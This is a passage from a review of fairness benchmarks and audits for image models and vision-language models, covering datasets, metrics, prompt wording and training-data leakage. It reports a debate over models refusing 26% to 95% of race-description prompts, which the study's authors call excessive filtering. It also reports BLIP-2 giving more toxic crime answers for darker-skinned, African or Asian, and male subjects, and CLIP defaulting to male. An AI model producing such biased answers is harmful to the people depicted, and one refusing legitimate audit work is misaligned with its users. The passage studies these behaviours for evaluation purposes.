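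The Fair Fairness Benchmark (*FFB*; Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of these projects by number of experiments, with 45,079 run over 14,428 hours of processor time. Most of its 14 datasets are tables of personal records. The image tests are three CelebA tasks (attractive, wavy hair and smiling) and one on UTKFace, with pictures only 48 pixels wide.

Han and colleagues first tested which datasets show a difference between groups at all, training ordinary networks ten times on each dataset with a new random split and seed every time. On a set of 1,000 German loan records, the equalized odds measure for gender averaged 14.5 with a standard deviation of 11.6. The difference in such a dataset can be serious or almost absent depending on the split, so a method tested on a single split may appear to remove a difference that was never stable. Han and colleagues advise against using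 such datasets to compare methods. The same check would be worthwhile for UTKFace, which is small and has no official split.

In the Fair Fairness Benchmark, the best method overall was HSIC, which penalises statistical dependence between a network's predictions and the sensitive attribute. None of the other four comparisons included it. Tan and colleagues object that the benchmark covers mostly methods from before 2021 and tunes them too little. Even so, HSIC's absence from the other comparisons shows that a study's ranking means little beyond the methods it tested.

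### Two results for CelebA

All five studies use CelebA, but not in the same way.

| | Task label | Training data | Settings | Runs | Ordinary training in the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Sun | Blond hair | 93,141 images | Mostly from the original papers | 10 | No |
| Tan and colleagues | Wavy hair | Random 80% of the collection | 100 to 200 searches per method | 5 | Yes |
| Sarridis and colleagues | Blond hair | Version with a 90% skew | Mostly from the original papers | 5 | No |
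| Han and colleagues | Attractive, wavy hair, smiling | Random splits | Several strengths of each method | 10 for ordinary training | Yes |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Blond hair | Natural skew, 0.86% blond men | Searched for each method | 1 | Yes |

Two studies' results for bias mimicking on CelebA cannot be compared directly because they report equalized odds differently. Yang and Sun, who call bias mimicking the best of their 13 methods at balancing fairness and accuracy, report an equalized odds difference of 0.247. Tan and colleagues report an equalized odds score of 78.84.

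Tan and colleagues subtract the difference from 100, so their number rises as the difference shrinks, while the other number falls. Subtracting their number from 100 gives a difference of 21.2 points, which looks close to 24.7.

The formulas also differ. The 24.7 is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates, while the 21.2 is the average of the two differences. However, Yang and Sun also publish the average, under another name.

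| Average of the two differences, in points | Yang and Sun, blond hair | Tan and colleagues, wavy hair |
|---|---|---|
| Bias mimicking | 14.9 | 21.2 |
| Separate classifiers | 14.1 | 19.4 |
| Ordinary training | Not reported | 18.1 |

Even with the same formula, these results cannot be compared. Bias mimicking has a smaller difference in the first column, but that column is for blond hair, which has better labels than wavy hair and a different link with gender. The training images also differ, because Yang and Sun's version of CelebA leaves out most of the images of non-blond women, while Tan and colleagues sampled from the whole collection. Tan and colleagues also apparently split the data by image, so most people in their test set probably also appear in their training set. The official split avoids this overlap.

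Researchers usually deal with such problems by comparing a method with ordinary training in the same study. In Tan and colleagues' study, bias mimicking did worse than ordinary training, with lower accuracy and a larger difference on every fairness measure they report. Yang and Sun's study lacks this baseline, so we can't tell from the published numbers whether bias mimicking improved on ordinary training there, or whether the two studies agree.

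### A shared set of datasets

One remedy is for every study to use the same datasets, splits, measures and settings for ordinary training. A researcher with a new method could then run it once and add a row to an existing table. This would save a great deal of computing, judging by how much Tan and colleagues and Han and colleagues used, and it would let small research groups compare their methods properly. Sarridis and colleagues, who complain that each study picks its own datasets and measures, built VB-Mitigator so that others can add new methods, and the other benchmark teams have also published their code. But each team chose different tasks, so there are now several standards instead of one.

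The main objection to a shared set of datasets is that people will design methods to do well on it. If dozens of groups keep the ideas that raise the score on the same 180 blond men, some of the apparent progress will be luck. Yang and Sun take the reversals in their table as a sign that many methods already overfit to particular datasets. Their evidence is mixed. According to their list of earlier uses, the two methods that did best on UTKFace by race had not been tried on that test before. The reversals may instead occur because methods depend on assumptions, such as evenly opposed skews, that hold in some datasets and not in others. In that case too, a small fixed set would favor methods whose assumptions happen to hold in it.

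Mistakes in a shared set also persist across studies. The German loan records are one of the three most popular datasets in fairness research. Their documentation shows that nobody can reliably recover a borrower's sex from the data, yet Fabris and colleagues cite eight recent papers that use sex as the sensitive attribute. If wavy hair became the standard CelebA task, researchers might spend years reducing a difference that comes partly from the labels.

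On balance, researchers should share the splits, the measures and a well-tuned ordinary network for a few common datasets, which takes little effort and removes most of the obstacles above. They should also test each method on at least one dataset that its designers did not look at while developing it. Shrestha and colleagues also object to tuning a method on images with the same skew as the test set, because developers often do not know what images a model will be used on. Shrestha and colleagues found that results depend heavily on the tuning images.

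### What a study should publish

Fabris and colleagues recommend datasheets, a standard form with more than fifty questions about how a dataset came about and what is in it. A datasheet describes the dataset, however, and most of the problems in this section come from what researchers did with it afterwards. For each experiment they should also publish the following:

- The exact version of the dataset and where it came from. "Biased MNIST" refers to at least two different datasets, and "CelebA" to many selections of images.
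- The task label and the sensitive attribute, who assigned them, and which answer counts as 1. On UTKFace, Yang and Sun predict gender and compare ages, while Han and colleagues predict age and compare genders.
- Any merged categories, with exact boundaries. Tan and colleagues count skin patients aged 0 to 60 as young and those aged 60 and above as old, which leaves the 60-year-olds in both groups.
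- Files that list every training, validation and test image. A ratio such as 8:1:1 is not enough, because a new random split gives different images.
- The number of images in every cell of every part, counted by the same code that loads the data. Tan and colleagues' summary describes UTKFace as 57.6% White, but White faces make up about 42.5% of the collection, so the two percentages have evidently changed places.
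- The tuning: which settings the researchers tried, how many combinations each method got, which images they used to choose, and by what rule. Shrestha and colleagues note that the paper introducing Learning from Failure gives no details of how its inventors chose their final networks. Ordinary training needs the same budget as the new method.
- The seeds, and the result of every run. Sarridis and colleagues fix all their seeds but warn that different hardware and software can still change the outcome slightly, so a seed alone does not guarantee the same network.
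- The code for the fairness measures, with a note on whether higher or lower is fairer, and each network's answer for every test image. With the answers, anyone can calculate a measure that the original researchers left out.

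## Testing finished models, including vision-language models

An auditor with a finished model needs only test images, but cannot retrain the model to find out why it treats groups differently. If the auditor suspects that bad lighting is the cause, the only check is to compare well-lit pictures of one group with well-lit pictures of another, which requires lighting labels. For an audit, a few thousand images with detailed labels are often more useful than a hundred thousand labelled only for gender and age.

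### Four datasets for audits

Besides FHIBE, the main candidates are two datasets from Meta and one from Google. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) labels people in everyday photographs. *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of short videos that people were paid to record of themselves. Google's MIAP (More Inclusive Annotations for People) adds new labels to part of Open Images.

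| | FHIBE | Casual Conversations v2 | FACET | MIAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10,318 images, 1,981 people | 26,467 videos, 5,567 people | About 32,000 images, 50,000 people | 100,000 images, 454,331 boxes around people |
| Groups | Pronouns, age, ancestry, skin tone | Gender, age, language, disability, skin tone | Gender presentation, age group, skin tone | Gender presentation, age range |
| Source of group labels | The people pictured | The people pictured, except skin tone | Trained annotators | Annotators |
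| Labels that may explain a difference | Pose, actions, hair, scene, weather, lighting, camera, visible body parts | Recording set-up, activity, physical features | Hair, lighting, headwear, visibility | Few |
| Geography | 81 countries or areas; 45% Africa, 41% Asia and Oceania | Seven countries; 50% Asia, 43% Latin America | 50% Europe, 36% Asia and Oceania | 43% North America, 36% Europe |

The regional shares come from Xiang and colleagues, who took those for FACET and MIAP from an earlier estimate.

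Only FACET comes with an ordinary classification task. Annotators put each person into one of 52 classes, such as nurse, dancer or gardener. All the classes occur in ImageNet-21k, a large training collection, so an auditor can test models trained on that collection without changing them. FACET also supports detection (drawing a box around each person), segmentation (marking the person's exact outline) and visual grounding (finding what a phrase describes). MIAP is mainly for detection. Open Images has labels for whole pictures, but they are incomplete because annotators checked only the labels that a program had proposed.

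FHIBE's makers tested eight kinds of specialised model on it. These models find people or faces, outline them, locate joints, label the parts of a face, match two faces, or reconstruct and sharpen portraits, but none assigns a single label to a picture. An auditor can still test a classifier on FHIBE by using one of its other labels, such as indoors or outdoors, as the task label. Casual Conversations v2 has no boxes or outlines, so it can't be used to test detection or segmentation. Meta AI's *Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023) says it is mainly for assessing trained vision and audio models.

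Each dataset has gaps that its totals don't show. In FACET, annotators saw two-thirds of the people as male, and 37% of the people have no skin-tone label. MIAP has no skin-tone labels, and its public version lists the gender of everyone labelled "young" as unknown, so it can't be used to compare girls with boys. FHIBE has few older people. Grouping people by age, skin tone, and gender or pronouns together gives a median of 42 images per group in FHIBE and 284 in FACET.

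The datasets made with consent are also less varied. Xiang and colleagues compared datasets by Vendi score, which is roughly the number of completely different pictures that would have the same variety as the dataset. Two datasets made with consent, Casual Conversations v2 and FHIBE, scored 42 and 70, compared with 94 for FACET and 151 for MIAP. Most people in Casual Conversations v2 are indoors, facing the camera, with only their head and shoulders showing, so a model that does well on that dataset may still fail on a picture of someone walking away down a dark street.

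A detection test needs every person marked. Schumann, Ricco and colleagues (2021), in *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness*, found that Open Images annotators had drawn boxes only for the most specific labels proposed for a training picture. If the program proposed "woman" and "person" but not "man", annotators drew boxes around the women but not the men beside them. The new MIAP labels added people to 30,474 of the 100,000 images. A detector tested on the old labels could miss all of those people without lowering its score.

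### Two datasets that disagreed about skin tone

Xiang and colleagues ran the same person detectors on FHIBE and FACET. The detectors did better on people with darker skin in FHIBE, but on people with lighter skin in FACET. An auditor who used only one dataset would have reported a bias without knowing that its direction depended on the dataset.

Gustafson and colleagues had already measured the FACET difference for Faster R-CNN, a common detector trained on COCO. Their test compares the detector's box with the annotator's:

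IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

A person counts as found if the intersection over union (IoU) reaches a chosen threshold, and recall is the share of people found.

| Skin tone (Monk scale) | Recall at IoU 0.5 | Recall at IoU 0.75 | Average, IoU 0.5 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, lightest | 98.4% | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 82.6% | 74.1% |
| 10, darkest | 96.5% | 80.4% | 72.6% |

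At the loose threshold, the detector found nearly everyone. The recall gap between lighter and darker skin grew to 4.6 points at the stricter threshold, so much of the gap comes from how precisely the detector places the box. The gap also varies with hair type. Among bald people, recall at the stricter threshold was 87.8% for the three lightest skin tones and 77.5% for the three darkest. Among people with straight hair, it was slightly higher for darker skin, at 85.6% against 84.8%.

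To explain the opposite result on FHIBE, Xiang and colleagues used its other labels:

1. Record how well the detector did on each image.
2. Train a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict that score from the image's labels.
3. Keep the labels that help the prediction most, usually about six.
4. Fit a single decision tree to them, to see whether each goes with better or worse detection.
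5. Compare the skin tones again among images that are alike in an important label.

Detection scores varied with body pose (lying down, for example), contact between people such as hugging, the shape of the image, and the number of visible keypoints. FHIBE marks 33 keypoints, which are positions on the body such as the left foot or the right eye. A low count usually means something hides part of the body. Faster R-CNN did better when more keypoints were visible. Among images with many visible keypoints, Xiang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between skin tones.

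Partly hidden bodies can reverse a result. Suppose a detector finds 95% of fully visible people and 75% of partly hidden ones, regardless of skin tone.

| | Darker skin: partly hidden | Darker skin: found | Lighter skin: partly hidden | Lighter skin: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 10% | 93% | 30% | 89% |
| Dataset 2 | 30% | 89% | 10% | 93% |

The detector treats everyone alike, yet each dataset shows a gap of four points, in opposite directions.

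This analysis explains the FHIBE result well but leaves some doubt. Differences are harder to detect in a smaller set of images, so "not significant" may partly reflect the smaller sample. The size of the remaining difference, with its margin of error, would be more informative. A difference among partly hidden people may also be a real fault, since a car's detection system must work for a pedestrian partly hidden behind a parked van. The analysis explains FACET's result less well. FACET records how visible each person is, so repeating the comparison there with only fully visible people would test the explanation directly.

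The skin-tone labels differ too. People in FHIBE chose their own skin tone from the six Fitzpatrick types. In FACET, three annotators each picked at least two neighbouring steps on the ten-step Monk scale, and one person can count towards several steps. "Darker skin" therefore means slightly different things in the two results. Lighting complicates the comparison further, because a shadow changes both a person's apparent skin tone and how difficult the picture is. FACET's lighting labels help with this, and *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) used them together with skin tone to look for such confounding factors in object detection.

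### Other differences that FHIBE's labels helped explain

Face detectors did better on people with she/her pronouns than on people with he/him pronouns. For one detector, RetinaFace, a lack of visible hair was an important factor. The men without visible hair were often bald, which made their faces harder to find. Fewer women had no visible hair, and those who did usually wore a close-fitting head covering that left the outline of the face clear.

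Programs that label the parts of a face did worse on older people, and Xiang and colleagues traced much of that to grey or white facial hair. Face verification was less accurate for people with she/her pronouns, whose hairstyles varied more from picture to picture. The researchers suggest that a developer could make the program less sensitive to hairstyle instead of collecting more photographs of women. An auditor who recorded only gender would have been led to collect more photographs, which is more intrusive.

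These findings are associations, so a label that predicts errors may not cause them. They are also specific to the models tested, and an audit of one face detector is a poor guide to another. MTCNN, another face detector, did best on people with she/her pronouns, the second-lightest skin type and African ancestry, and worst on people with he/him pronouns, the fourth skin type and European ancestry. RetinaFace did worst on a group with African ancestry.

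### Turning a label into a question

Developers train vision-language models on pictures together with text. These models have no fixed list of labels, so the tester has to put the task into words. How to do that depends on the kind of model.

CLIP converts a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. Tan and colleagues tested it on CelebA's wavy-hair label with two captions, "A photo of a person with wavy hair" and the same with "non-wavy". The answer is the caption with the higher similarity:

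similarity = (v · c) / (|v| |c|)

where v is the picture's list of numbers and c the caption's. They tested BLIP-2 in the same way.

LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and Llama write text, so the tester gives them each picture with a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the person wavy-haired?" For FairFace's seven race categories, the model has to reply with a number. A program then compares each reply with the dataset's label and calculates accuracy and error rates for each group, as for any classifier. AUC cannot be calculated because these models do not give a reliable score for each picture, so Tan and colleagues left them out of their two skin-disease tests.

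CelebA's wavy-hair labels are unreliable, so a model that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong.

### Accuracy and gaps for six kinds of model

The table shows Tan and colleagues' February 2026 results for the largest version of each text-generating model. The gap is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between women and men on CelebA and FACET, and between White and other faces on UTKFace. The first row is the score from always giving the more common answer, calculated from the label shares in the paper.

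| Accuracy / gap | CelebA, wavy hair | UTKFace, gender | FACET, visible face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 68% | 52% | 67% |
| Ordinary training on the dataset | 86.6% / 6.8 | 92.8% / 2.3 | 67.6% / 4.3 |
| CLIP | 74.1% / 16.0 | 96.7% / 1.9 | 33.1% / 7.1 |
| BLIP-2 | 47.4% / 18.1 | 94.2% / 0.5 | 41.2% / 3.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 44.8% / 20.8 | 97.1% / 1.8 | 58.1% / 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 68.8% / 4.7 | 96.8% / 2.4 | 68.4% / 6.0 |
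| Gemma 3 27B | 74.0% / 4.5 | 97.3% / 0.9 | 57.8% / 1.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.7% / 7.6 | 97.0% / 1.7 | 67.5% / 3.8 |

On UTKFace, all of these models beat a network trained on the dataset itself, and the gaps were small. Each run used about 2,400 test faces, so a gap of a point or two is not much larger than sampling error, and the ranking by gap is not very reliable.

Tan and colleagues conclude from the other two datasets that large models still have fairness problems. They may be right, but the first row of the table weakens their evidence. On FACET, no model beat a program that always answers "no" by more than about a point. CLIP's 33.1% is almost exactly what a program that always answers "yes" would score, and CLIP did answer "yes" at nearly the same rate for women and men. Its gap of 7.1 points therefore mostly reflects how often women's and men's faces are visible in FACET's photographs,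 and is very little evidence of how CLIP treats either group.

The same happens on CelebA. BLIP-2 and LLaVA score far below a constant "no" and have the largest gaps. They also have some of the best equalized odds scores, above 97 out of 100, because a model that ignores the picture has the same error rates for every group. The useful results for an auditor are from models that score well above the constant answer, which here are Llama 4 Scout and, less clearly, CLIP and Gemma 3. The last two have nearly the same accuracy but gaps of 16.0 and 4.5 points, which suggests a real difference between them.

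Larger models were usually more accurate, but not consistently fairer. These averages cover CelebA, UTKFace, FairFace, FACET and Waterbirds.

| | Parameters, in billions | Average accuracy | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 / 13 / 34 | 68.2% / 69.9% / 70.8% | 3.9 / 5.7 / 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 / 32 / 72 | 77.4% / 72.7% / 78.4% | 2.9 / 7.7 / 3.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 / 12 / 27 | 67.3% / 73.5% / 75.8% | 10.5 / 2.1 / 3.2 |
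| Llama 3.2 | 11 / 90 | 74.5% / 76.0% | 10.1 / 11.1 |

Tan and colleagues advise choosing between model families before paying for a larger model. The advice is reasonable, but one bad result can dominate an average of five results. The mid-sized Qwen model had a gap of 25.3 points on CelebA, where its accuracy was only 42.6%. Without CelebA, its average gap is 3.2 points, about the same as for the smaller and larger Qwen models.

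All the models in these tables date from 2021 to 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the scores do not describe the models people use now. They are more useful for showing what can go wrong in such a test.

### Wording, answer format and refusals

Tan and colleagues put the same question to four models in three wordings. The table gives accuracy and gap for wavy hair.

| Accuracy / gap | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
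|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 46.5% / 13.0 | 53.8% / 12.0 | 50.3% / 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 42.6% / 25.3 | 33.5% / 31.3 | 37.1% / 32.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.2% / 1.8 | 63.8% / 3.9 | 74.8% / 23.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 82.0% / 9.6 | 81.3% / 10.2 | Not scored |

The results for wavy hair varied more with the wording than Tan and colleagues suggest when they describe their results as broadly consistent, with a few extreme cases. Gemma 3 had the smallest gap of the four models under the first wording but a gap of 23.6 points under the third, while its accuracy went up. The third wording, which was phrased as classifying hair texture, probably made Gemma 3 answer "no" more often. Only about 15% of the men in CelebA have the wavy-hair label, compared with nearly half of the women, so extra "no" answers help accuracy on men much more. The third wording also led Llama to reply in the wrong form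 so often that Tan and colleagues left it out.

The form of the answer can matter even more. On Waterbirds, Llama 3.2 90B was 77.6% accurate when it had to choose between "landbird" and "waterbird", and its accuracy differed by 28.6 points between the two backgrounds. When Tan and colleagues instead asked it to describe the bird and searched the description for species names and other keywords, its accuracy rose to 95.2% and the gap shrank to 2.8 points, which removed much of its apparent reliance on the background. The smallest Gemma 3 model improved almost as much.

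A keyword search of free-text replies has to match whole words, since "woman" contains "man", and someone should read a sample of the replies to check the sorting. A good audit uses several prompt wordings, fixed in advance, and reports the result for each. Gemma 3's gap was largest with the most accurate wording, and reporting only the wording with the smallest gap would have hidden the problem.

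Some models decline to answer. When Tan and colleagues asked for a description of the ethnic and cultural background of people in FairFace, the three LLaVA models refused between 26% and 47% of the time. The smaller Llama 3.2 model refused for 81.1% of the pictures and the larger one for 95.0%, which left too few answers to score. Tan and colleagues complain that excessive safety filtering makes a model impossible to test. One could equally say that the models are right not to guess a stranger's race and that the test was badly chosen. An auditor can avoid this problem by asking about something harmless, such as glasses or the setting, and using race only to group the results.

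Refusals can distort a comparison of accuracy between groups. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 pictures from one group and gets 810 right, but answers only 300 of 1,000 from another and gets 285 right. Accuracy is 90% for the first group and 95% for the second if only answered pictures are counted, but 81% and 28.5% if all pictures are counted. The report should give the shares of pictures that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and refused to answer for each group.

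### Associations in CLIP and BLIP-2

A test with one right answer per picture may miss associations that a model has learned. Xiang and colleagues therefore had CLIP choose among sixteen captions about gender, some of them neutral, for FHIBE's pictures. CLIP chose a neutral caption for 69% of the people with he/him pronouns but only 38% of those with she/her pronouns, which suggests that it treats people as male by default. Its errors depended on hairstyle, and it often described men with long hair as women.

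They also used CLIP to classify each picture as indoor or outdoor, with four captions for each class so that the result didn't depend on a single phrase. Then they blacked out the person and repeated the test. Accuracy rose for indoor pictures and fell for outdoor ones, which suggests that CLIP associates the presence of a person with the outdoors. The effect was particularly strong for people of African ancestry. This is better evidence than a count of CLIP's predictions because it compares each picture with an edited copy of itself. CLIP also linked people of African or Asian ancestry with rural settings, but that finding is harder to interpret unless the comparison accounts for how many of their pictures really were rural.

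When asked why someone was likeable, BLIP-2 often gave the person's gender as the reason. When asked what crime someone had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people with darker skin, African or Asian ancestry, or he/him pronouns. No dataset label can make an answer to the crime question correct, and a model should reject the question, so the measure is the rate of toxic answers in each group. Xiang and colleagues picked the questions that BLIP-2 was most likely to answer. This makes the overall rate a poor estimate for ordinary use, but it does not obviously explain the differences between groups.

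FACET provides a more conventional test of CLIP, using its 52 classes as task labels. It measures the difference in recall between groups within a class, which is the equal opportunity difference. CLIP's recall was higher for dancers (by 21.7 percentage points) and nurses (12.9) when annotators perceived them as women, and for gardeners (16.4) and skateboarders (8.8) when annotators perceived them as men. These are the largest differences among the 52 classes, and some will be there by chance, because FACET has fewer than 200 people perceived as women per class on average.

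### Whether the models have seen the test images

Developers collect much of the training data for vision-language models from the web, which is also the source of the pictures in CelebA and UTKFace, so leakage is possible here too. A caption that names a celebrity would be enough to reveal the person's gender. The effect may differ between groups, since some people's photographs appear on far more websites than others'.

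Xiang and colleagues mention this kind of leakage as a potential problem for tests that reuse scraped pictures, but do not measure it. Direct evidence would require searching the training data for copies of the test images, which outsiders can do only if the developer has published that data.

For some datasets, overlap with a model's training data is easy to check. Of MIAP's 100,000 images, 70,000 come from the training part of Open Images, so an auditor whose model was trained on Open Images should use only the other 30,000. FACET's images all come from SA-1B, a collection that Meta released for training segmentation models. Gustafson and colleagues forbid training on FACET's labels, but a model may still have been trained on the images through SA-1B.

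BLIP-2 and LLaVA scored below 50% on wavy hair in CelebA, which is some indirect evidence that they had not memorised its labels. They may still have seen the pictures, with other text or none. The high scores on UTKFace do not show whether the models had memorised its labels, because a large model can easily tell women from men in a clear portrait without having done so.

FHIBE is safer in this respect, at least for models trained before its release in November 2025. Participants could submit old photographs, some of which may already have been online, but Sony searched the web for copies and removed all the pictures of 70 people after finding a match for at least one picture of each. FHIBE's terms also forbid ordinary training, which is why Hutiri and Hoag recommend no split into training and test images. But anyone can register and download the files, so the ban works only if people obey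 it. For a model trained after the release, an auditor should ask the developer whether FHIBE was excluded from the training data.

If the developer will not say whether the model was trained on the public dataset, new photographs are the best check. An auditor can ask a few hundred volunteers for pictures that have never been online, ask the model the same questions about them, and compare the scores with those on the public dataset. A much higher score on the public pictures would be a reason to suspect that the model was trained on them. The new pictures might also be harder, so the two sets should match in lighting, pose and distance from the camera. When the model is an online service, the auditor should also find out whether the provider keeps uploaded images, because it may use them to train its next model.
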